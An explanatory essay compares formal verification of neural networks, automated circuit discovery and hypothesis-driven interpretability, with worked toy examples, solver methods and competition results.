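# Automated search and hypothesis-driven insight in understanding what a neural network computes

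## Three ways to find out what a network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs score well on some objective, and nobody writes down the procedure that the finished network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Yet anyone who has the model file can read every weight, change any of them and run the network again.

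Researchers have three main ways to find out what a neural network computes. They can have a program prove a statement about the network's outputs, run a search for the parts that produce a particular behaviour, or guess how the network works and test the guess. The first comes from formal verification, which computer scientists originally developed for conventional programs and hardware. The other two belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks.

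### A network small enough to read

The simplest networks consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and puts the results through a fixed nonlinear function. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition in similar terms. A neuron is one such weighted sum together with its nonlinear function. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's activation is the value it outputs, which changes with the network's input even though the weights stay fixed after training.

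Here is a complete network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, two neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
y = h₁ + h₂

The network's six weights are 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. On the input (5, 2), the activations are 3 and 0, and the output is 3. On (2, 5), the activations are 0 and 3, and the output is again 3. After a minute or so, most people see that the network computes the absolute difference between *a* and *b*. Readers supply this description, which is not among the weights, after they notice that at most one neuron is ever above zero and work out what each neuron measures.

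GPT-2 Small is a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers still often study it. Like today's language models, it is a transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how its parts fit together. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer adds something to that stream. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others, then adds a mixture of their contents in those proportions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons like those above, and it works on each position separately. Because heads and MLPs all add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus everything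 they have added so far, so researchers can ask what a single head contributed.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a 2022 essay by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program (the machine instructions that a computer runs) and its activations to the contents of the computer's memory. A programmer writes readable source code and then compiles it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah pointed out that training goes straight from an objective to parameters, with nothing like source code in between.

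It is impossible to find out what a network computes by listing its output for every input, because there are too many possible inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size used in a standard set of handwritten digits, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different values at 256 shades per pixel. The parameters are a finite description of what the network does on all of them. Olah hopes that people can learn to read this description, though he expects this to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large computer program.

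Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far complete access to a system helps in understanding it. They used neuroscientists' methods to study the chip that ran the Atari game console, which engineers understand at every level. They had the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation good enough to play Donkey Kong. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and some transistors stopped only one. This showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors did. They carry out simple general operations, such as addition, that a given game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

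Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of running a whole game, which mixes many computations. For the same reason, interpretability researchers tend to study narrow behaviours.

### Graphs, circuits and patches

Researchers represent a network as a computation graph. The nodes are neurons, attention heads or whole layers, depending on the level of detail, and the edges carry values between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour.

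The basic experiment is patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with another value, lets the rest of the computation run, and sees what changes. On the input (5, 2), the small network has h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0. Setting h₁ to zero drops the output from 3 to 0, while setting h₂ to zero changes nothing because it was already zero. Replacing h₂ with 3, its value on the input (2, 5), raises the output from 3 to 6. This shows that h₂ also affects the output, which setting it to zero did not reveal.

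Whether h₂ matters on this input therefore depends on the replacement value. The usual options are zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on a different input. Conmy and colleagues prefer the last, citing an argument that zeros and averages put a network into states it would not normally reach. Values from a different input can do this too. No input to the small network makes both neurons equal to 3, so the output of 6 comes from a state that the network never reaches by itself.

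The procedure is the same in a language model. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while substituting activations from "the capital of Italy is". If patching a component moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city.

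Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit's output matches the whole network's when everything outside the circuit is patched. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here *m* is a score for the behaviour, G is the whole network, C is the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ is the network with the circuit's components patched as well. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole network, and 0 means it does no better than the fully patched network. The value can fall outside that range. For language models, *m* is usually the gap between the model's scores for a right and a wrong next token.

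A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the inputs used to measure it. With the output *y* as the score and zero as the patch, a circuit containing only h₁ has a faithfulness of 1 on the input (5, 2) and 0 on (2, 5). If a researcher tested only pairs in which the first number was larger, the circuit would look perfect, and the researcher would naturally conclude that the network subtracts *b* from *a*.

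### Three questions

**Verification** checks whether a property holds on every input in a set. Somebody first writes a specification, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs. A solver then looks for an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that none exists, the property is proved. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that safety-critical uses call for more than ordinary testing, which covers only the inputs tried. For the small network with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, the claim "the output never exceeds 1" is provable, while "the output never exceeds 0.5" has the counterexample (1, 0). The property researchers study most is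 local robustness, which means that a classifier keeps the same label for every image within a small distance of a given one.

**Which parts produce a behaviour?** Automated circuit discovery addresses this question. A search algorithm patches edges or estimates the effect of patching them, discards those with little influence, and returns the remaining subgraph. If run on examples in which *a* is larger, it would return h₁ and the edges into and out of it. The result does not include an explanation of what h₁ computes.

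**What algorithm do those parts carry out?** A person proposes a mechanistic hypothesis, a claim about which algorithm the network runs and which components carry out its steps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call these the "what" and the "where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. For the small network, the hypothesis might be that h₁ holds the amount by which *a* exceeds *b*, h₂ holds the amount by which *b* exceeds *a*, and the output adds them. If so, h₁ should be 7 on (9, 2), and copying that value into the run on (5, 2) should give an output of 7, which it does. The result is an explanation in words or code, along with a record of the tests it has passed.

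| Question | Method | What people supply | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a property hold on every input in a set? | Verification | A specification | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer in the time allowed |
| Which parts produce a behaviour? | Automated circuit discovery | Example inputs, a score, a choice of graph | A subgraph |
| What algorithm do the parts carry out? | Human hypothesis testing | A guess and a way to test it | An explanation in words or code |

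An answer to one question may not answer the others. The proof that the small network's output never exceeds 1 is not evidence that the network computes a difference, because a network that always outputs zero also never exceeds 1.

### What people decide and what programs do

All three approaches involve both human work and programs, but verification and circuit discovery can roughly be called automated and the remaining approach hypothesis-driven.

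A solver needs a specification, and a person has to decide what is worth proving. Local robustness requires only that the label stay the same across a neighbourhood, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would satisfy it.

Circuit search still depends on human choices. Conmy and colleagues describe three steps: choosing a behaviour with a dataset and a score, choosing how finely to divide the network, and running a long series of patching experiments. Their algorithm automates only the patching. One of their test cases uses sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a two-digit number above 17. People noticed this behaviour, wrote the sentences and decided to score it by comparing the probability of later years with that of earlier ones. Researchers must then work out what the surviving components do. In *Can Language Model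 Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report that this step remains largely manual.

Rai and colleagues call even the existing automated searches "hypothesis-driven", because they average over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, an approach that assumes the model handles all the examples in the same way. To test this assumption, they varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four simple tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant in three language models. Each circuit remained faithful on the other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs. Transfer worked in only one direction in 86 pairs and failed in both directions in 7. One-way transfer is ambiguous, since one mechanism may contain the other. Still, the assumption of a single mechanism seems too strong to leave untested.

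Hypothesis testing relies heavily on programs. A researcher may arrive at a guess by intuition, but checking it usually means running patching code over many prompts. Khan and colleagues also hand the guessing to a language model, which proposes a component's role, writes and runs code to test the proposal, and revises it when the test refutes it. I think the approaches differ mostly in where human judgement enters and whether a later step can catch a bad judgement.

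### Scaling, reliability and failure modes

Three standards help in comparing methods that return such different things.

Scaling is how the work a method requires grows with the network and the question. Verification is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so the running time of every known algorithm grows steeply in the worst case, although practical tools have improved quickly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) described networks of more than a few million neurons as still a challenge. The computation a circuit search needs depends on how many edges it must test and how many runs of the model each test takes. Explanations have been limited mainly by researchers' time. Longer behaviours are also hard to handle. Barez and colleagues observe that most circuit methods explain the choice of a single token,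 whereas the behaviours people worry about may unfold over many.

An answer's reliability is how strongly it justifies a belief about the network. A sound proof covers every input in the specified set. A faithfulness score is an average over a sample of inputs, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can approximate a model well across a dataset but poorly on individual examples. An untested explanation is a hypothesis, and they complain in the same review that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

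Even proofs depend on the software that produces them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools in the field's annual competition earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, they require a counterexample from the tool that reported a violation, because they can check the counterexample by running the network on it.

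The last standard is how a method fails, and in particular whether the user can tell. When a solver runs out of time, it reports no result, so the user knows it failed. When a specification leaves out the dangerous case, the proof is still correct but doesn't cover that case, and nothing alerts the user. A circuit search can return a faithful subgraph that merges two mechanisms, and the user can't tell this from the score. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations and found several incompatible ones that passed the same tests perfectly. A researcher who had stopped at the first would have had no sign that the others existed.

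## Proving properties of a network with solvers

A solver can prove or disprove a claim about every input in a continuous range because it works on the network's equations instead of listing the inputs. However, the search can grow very quickly with the number of neurons.

### The verification problem

Write f for the network, P for the specification's condition on the inputs, and Q for the condition that the output must never meet. The solver has to answer one question:

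Is there an input x for which P(x) and Q(f(x)) are both true?

Tools report "SAT" (satisfiable) when they find a counterexample, which means the property does not hold, and "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable) when they prove that it does. A tool may also give no answer because it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to decide.

For the claim that the absolute-difference network's output never exceeds 1, P is "*a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1", and Q is "y > 1". For local robustness, P is "every pixel lies within a small distance ε of its value in a given image", and Q is "some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one".

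### Turning a ReLU into constraints

Weighted sums are linear equations, and solvers have handled large systems of those for decades. The ReLUs cause the difficulty. Write z for a neuron's weighted sum and h for its output. Either the neuron is on, with z ≥ 0 and h = z, or it is off, with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. A yes-or-no variable d can record which. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

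h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·d
h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

When d is 1, the second and fourth lines force h = z. When d is 0, the first and third force h = 0. A network with n such neurons therefore becomes a list of linear inequalities with n yes-or-no variables. A neuron whose z can't change sign over the input set is always on or always off, so only the remaining, undecided neurons need a variable.

Solvers differ in how they use the yes-or-no variables. A SAT solver works only with true-or-false variables, so it can't do arithmetic on real numbers by itself. It tries values, derives their consequences, and uses each contradiction to rule out combinations. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") pairs a SAT solver with an arithmetic solver. The SAT solver picks which neurons are on, and the arithmetic solver checks whether any input fits that pattern and breaks the property. A mixed-integer solver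 begins by letting each d take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an easy linear problem. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the property is proved. If the solution contains a fractional d, the solver sets that d to 0 and then to 1, and solves both versions.

### Bounding the output

The inequalities above need values for l and u, and good bounds can sometimes finish the proof without any search. The simplest method pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Consider this network for x from 0 to 2:

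y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2. The second receives a value between −1 and 1, so it outputs a value between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −1 and 2. This range is correct but loose, because y = −1 would require x to be 0 in one neuron and 2 in the other.

Splitting the range at x = 1 gives two cases. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) is zero, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. When x is between 1 and 2, both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves that y stays between 0 and 1 over the whole range. Splitting would not be enough with plain ranges, because they give 0 to 2 for y on the upper half. The proof works because it keeps each neuron's output as an expression in x, so the two x's cancel.

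Linear bound propagation applies this idea to undecided neurons too, by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. For z from −1 to 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which joins the ends of the curve. The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Over the whole range of x from 0 to 2, the upper line gives ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2, so y ≥ x/2 ≥ 0. The lower line gives y ≤ x − α(x − 1). The maximum of this upper bound on y is 2 for α = 0, 1.5 for α = ½, and exactly 1 for α = 1, so choosing α = 1 proves the property without a split.

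The same method proves the claim about the absolute-difference network. Plain ranges allow an output of up to 2, but the upper lines are (a − b + 1)/2 and (b − a + 1)/2, which add up to 1, so the output can't exceed 1. In deeper networks the gaps between the lines build up from layer to layer, and often no choice of slopes gives a tight enough bound, so the solver has to split the problem into cases.

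### Branch and bound

Most leading verifiers combine bounds with splitting. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. It finds good slopes α using gradient ascent, which is closely related to the method used to train networks. If the bounds rule out Q, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it splits a neuron into an "on" branch and an "off" branch, or cuts an input range in two, and computes new bounds for each branch. It discards every branch where a violation is impossible and splits the others again.

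Splitting on a neuron creates a technical problem that *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solves. In the example, the "off" branch adds the constraint x − 1 ≤ 0, but ordinary bound propagation still computes over the whole range from 0 to 2 and can't use it. On this branch y = x, so the bound comes out as 2. But 1 − x is never negative on this branch, which means that for any β ≥ 0:

y ≤ x + β(1 − x)

With β = 1, the right-hand side equals 1 for every x. Any non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can search for a good β along with the slopes instead of calling a slow linear-programming solver at every branch.

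For a ReLU network, the procedure must end, because once every neuron on a branch is either on or off, the network is linear there and the remaining problem is easy. But n undecided neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ branches, so 300 of them can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give a proof that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. They start from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. It consists of a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes at least one item in every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate a clause:

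1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for a clause is 0 if all three of its items are false and 1 otherwise. The negation of q is 1 − q. If the network adds up the results for all n clauses, its output can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which nobody has found.

A network's inputs can take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add a component to exclude these values, but it still allows 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero fixes this, because the expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between them.

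The construction also shows that a network's weights can implement any logic circuit, including a hash function, which cryptographers design so that nobody can recover the input from the output. Trained networks are usually easier to analyze than this worst case, and the practical question is how much easier.

### The aircraft experiments

Katz and colleagues tested this on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters,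 which can't rule out a bad advisory in an encounter that wasn't simulated.

The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. The simplex method starts with values that break some constraints and repairs them step by step. Reluplex also temporarily allows a neuron's output not to match its input, and repairs the mismatch in the same way. It splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs. In a test on eight easy queries, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex answered all of them, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver, answered three. Of four general SMT solvers, two answered two queries each and two answered none.

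The harder properties took much longer. One required that the score for "clear of conflict" stay below a threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took about 110 hours in total and more than 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the theoretical maximum number of splits. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons fixed all the others.

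These networks are now an easy test. The competition uses 186 combinations of network and property from the original study and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2025, three tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers can solve now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives results for seven tools. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 cases in total across the main-track benchmarks, or 95%. However, 1,080 of those cases come from one benchmark with tiny networks. Without that benchmark the share solved is 92%, and it varies widely between benchmarks.

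| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per case | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | about 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
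| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of cases. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a basic bounding method could settle, so the 64.5% success rate applies only to the harder images that remain.

Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every case for VGG-16, by far the largest network in the table. Some of those cases allow only one pixel to change, although others allow all 150,528 values to change. When little of the input varies, most neurons stay either on or off throughout, so the solver has few neurons to split.

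How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network's weights implement its function. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided neurons. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these cases, and the next best tool solved 35%.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained this way. Their creator ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 still timed out. Widening one of the networks raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images on which the tool could prove a correct and robust answer fell from 66.0% to 60.3%, and timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%.

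The 2026 competition had thirteen tools and 3,373 main-track cases, with time limits totaling 132 hours. The largest network was still VGG-16. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI assistance has evidently made it much quicker to write a competitive verifier, but verification still takes exponential time in the worst case.

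### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than their size suggests. A ReLU network becomes exactly linear once every neuron is fixed as on or off. Attention, however, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and passes scores through softmax, a smooth function that turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. These operations are curved, so splitting a range into smaller pieces makes straight-line bounds more accurate but never exact.

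The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made the vision transformers in the table shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads. It also replaced their layer normalisation, which rescales activations by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, whose scaling is fixed after training. The models sort small photographs into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

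α,β-CROWN proved this for 125 of 200 images, and the runner-up, PyRAT, for 83. No tool found a counterexample, but the team had already removed most images on which a standard attack succeeded. The 75 unsolved cases may therefore be robust, or they may contain violations that are hard to find. For scale, GPT-2 Small has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger of these models.

Verifiers can handle larger networks containing transformer parts if very few inputs vary. One competition benchmark uses networks that generate a road image and then estimate the distance to the vehicle in it. These networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some include a vision transformer. Only five inputs vary, each within a small range, and three verifiers solved all 21 cases in 2025.

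For text, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) considers only encoders, the type of transformer in BERT, which is often used for classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. The property is again robustness, here to changes of at most ε in the numbers representing the input. The method also looks for the largest ε for which the network is robust. If every synonym of a word lies within that distance, the proof covers all the substitutions at once. The attention step is still an active research problem, which *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) addresses.

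When a verifier fails on a transformer, it is often unclear whether the network is unsafe or the verifier is weak. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) removes this ambiguity by constructing attention networks that are provably robust, so a verifier that can't prove their robustness has missed an existing proof. The construction first ensures that the highest-scoring position in each row of attention scores stays the same for every allowed input. It then limits how far the attention output can move and gives the classifier a margin larger than that movement.

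All this work concerns a fixed output, such as a label or a distance. A chatbot's answer is a long sequence in which each token depends on the previous ones, so proving properties of it is a different problem, even with a much faster solver.

### False proofs and rounding

Verifiers are programs that can contain bugs, and a false proof looks just like a true one. To catch such errors, the α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, a benchmark that hides counterexamples where standard attacks usually miss them. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to each one, but two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, reported proofs of 12 and 18 of them. α,β-CROWN's perfect score means less than it seems to, because its own team designed the test. The false proofs are more informative, since NeuralSAT and CORA are mature tools that finished in the top four that year.

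Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round after almost every operation. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error at regular intervals and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results.

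Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the competition twice, once exactly and once allowing an error of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 cases. Under exact scoring, both tools received full credit and NNV came first. With the tolerance, NNV had 19 wrong answers and came last. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of the disagreement.

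Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. A counterexample must meet the input condition exactly, and the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If its output misses the forbidden condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still earns its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise another tool's proof. They accept that results very close to the boundary can still depend on numerical details. A more thorough solution would be for each solver to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

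### Proving the wrong property

One specification in the aircraft experiments turned out to be wrong, and nobody noticed until the solver produced counterexamples. This ACAS Xu property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks tested. The developers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. If the aircraft was already turning, "clear of conflict" could score badly even with the other aircraft far away.

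The opposite error is more dangerous because nothing draws attention to it. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks give sensible advice in certain situations, but not that aircraft following the advice avoid each other, which also depends on how the aircraft move and respond. The researchers suggested combining their method with an analysis of flight paths to account for this.

With language, even describing the set of inputs is difficult. The safeNLP benchmark covers two tasks, recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and recognising medical queries that call for care. Its creators generated variations of each sentence and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the lists and asked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Any proof covers many points that match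 no sentence, and it may leave out rewordings that the creators didn't generate. A counterexample may not match a real sentence either. The proof also excludes the language model that produces the numbers, so α,β-CROWN's perfect result on this benchmark applies only to the classifier.

Some useful properties are also awkward to state. Proving that a network treats every pair of similar inputs similarly, instead of checking only the surroundings of a few chosen inputs, requires comparing two runs of the network. The competition's standard format could not express this comparison until 2026. The new format can, but the solver must then handle two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues managed such proofs only for small networks.

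### Does a proof explain anything?

A common objection is that verification doesn't help anyone understand a network, since very different mechanisms can satisfy the same property. The full record of the solver's search shows more than whether the property holds, but a person can't read a million cases, and the solver chose them to tighten its bounds, not because they are meaningful.

A solver's search also produces useful information besides the final proof. Another ACAS Xu property required the network to either repeat the previous advisory or give "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Robustness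 proofs can also show how close an input is to a change of advisory. Around some inputs the advisory stayed the same for all changes up to 0.1, while around another it changed somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05.

The case splits in a proof can also reveal structure. In the worked example, the split at x = 1 produces two formulas, y = x below 1 and y = 1 above it. Together they give a complete explanation of the network, which passes its input through and caps it at 1.

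The objection seems right for the aircraft networks, because the splits show that relatively few neurons settle the rest, but not what those neurons represent. ReluSplitter strengthens the objection, since it can add undecided neurons without changing the function the network computes. Counterexamples are easier to use, but they show where a network goes wrong without identifying the parts responsible.

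Solvers are more useful for checking an existing explanation. Someone who guesses that the example network computes the smaller of x and 1 can define the forbidden condition as the network's output differing from that value. Checking the same two cases then proves the guess for every x from 0 to 2. Researchers have begun to apply this approach to circuits, but they have to find a circuit before they can check it.

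## Searching automatically for the parts that produce a behaviour

A circuit can include or omit each of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small's computation graph, so there are about 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, too many to try. Practical search algorithms delete edges one at a time, estimate the importance of every edge at once, or train adjustable switches.

### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023. It tries deleting each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal changes the model's behaviour too much.

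A researcher first chooses a behaviour, a score and two sets of prompts. In the greater-than task, where the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01, which removes the model's reason to prefer later end years. ACDC then works through the graph:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation. Take the whole graph as the starting circuit.
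2. Begin at the output and pick an edge that enters it.
3. Run the normal prompts with that edge's value replaced by the stored one, and measure how far the predictions are from the full model's.
4. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the other edges into that node, and then for each earlier node, back to the input.

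The usual distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. If D(C) is the distance between the current circuit C and the full model, ACDC deletes an edge when

D(C without the edge) − D(C) < τ

Once ACDC has deleted every edge out of a node, the edges into it can't affect the output, so ACDC deletes those too. It tests each edge only once, but each test requires running the model on all the prompts. One search, on a simplified graph, took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. The task was name completion. Given a sentence that mentions John and Mary and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the model should supply "John". Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

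Researchers had already found a circuit for the greater-than task by hand. Conmy and colleagues' version of it has 262 edges. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in that circuit, and they covered all five types of component that the researchers had identified.

ACDC therefore made no false discoveries by this standard, but it left out 194 edges, some of which may not matter. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so agreement with those circuits is an imperfect test.

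### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces thousands of separate experiments with one calculation. Let *e* be the value an edge carries on the normal prompt and *e′* its value on the corrupted prompt. Let L(*e*) be the score as a function of that value, with everything else unchanged. Patching measures L(*e′*) − L(*e*) directly. If L is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at *e* is enough to predict the change:

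L(*e′*) − L(*e*) ≈ (*e′* − *e*) × ∂L/∂*e*

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. When an edge carries a list of numbers, as it usually does, the program multiplies each difference by its own slope and adds the results.

Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give *e* and *e′* for every edge. One backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training, gives all the slopes. A transformer component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so all the edges into it can use the same gradient.

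Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of this estimate and kept the highest. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and, judging by the fitted line, were about twice as large as they should have been. Syed and colleagues recommended using attribution patching to narrow the graph and then running ACDC on what remains.

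### When the slope is misleading

The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which passes its input through and caps it at 1, shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose x is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching x lowers y from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and attribution patching would discard an edge that the output depends on completely. It can also overestimate the effect. If x goes from 0.5 to 2, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 1.5, but y rises by only 0.5.

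Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path between the two values. At five evenly spaced points from 0 to 2 (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the estimate becomes −0.8. With more points, the estimate approaches the correct value of −1.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applied this idea to circuits with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). The method blends the numbers representing the two prompts in five steps and averages the gradients across them. This also solves a problem with KL divergence, which is at its minimum when nothing has been patched. Its gradient there is zero, so ordinary attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

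Blending the prompts changes every activation in the model at once, so the average is not the exact effect of patching one edge, no matter how many steps the program takes. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates did not consistently have smaller errors, but did correlate better with the true effects and better identified the few most important edges.

The circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from ordinary attribution patching on all six tasks the researchers tried with GPT-2 Small. On choosing a verb to agree with its subject, ordinary attribution patching's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 edges, because the method scored the essential edge from the input to the first MLP too low. On name completion, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by the gap between the two names, while those from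 exact patching soon passed 0.8.

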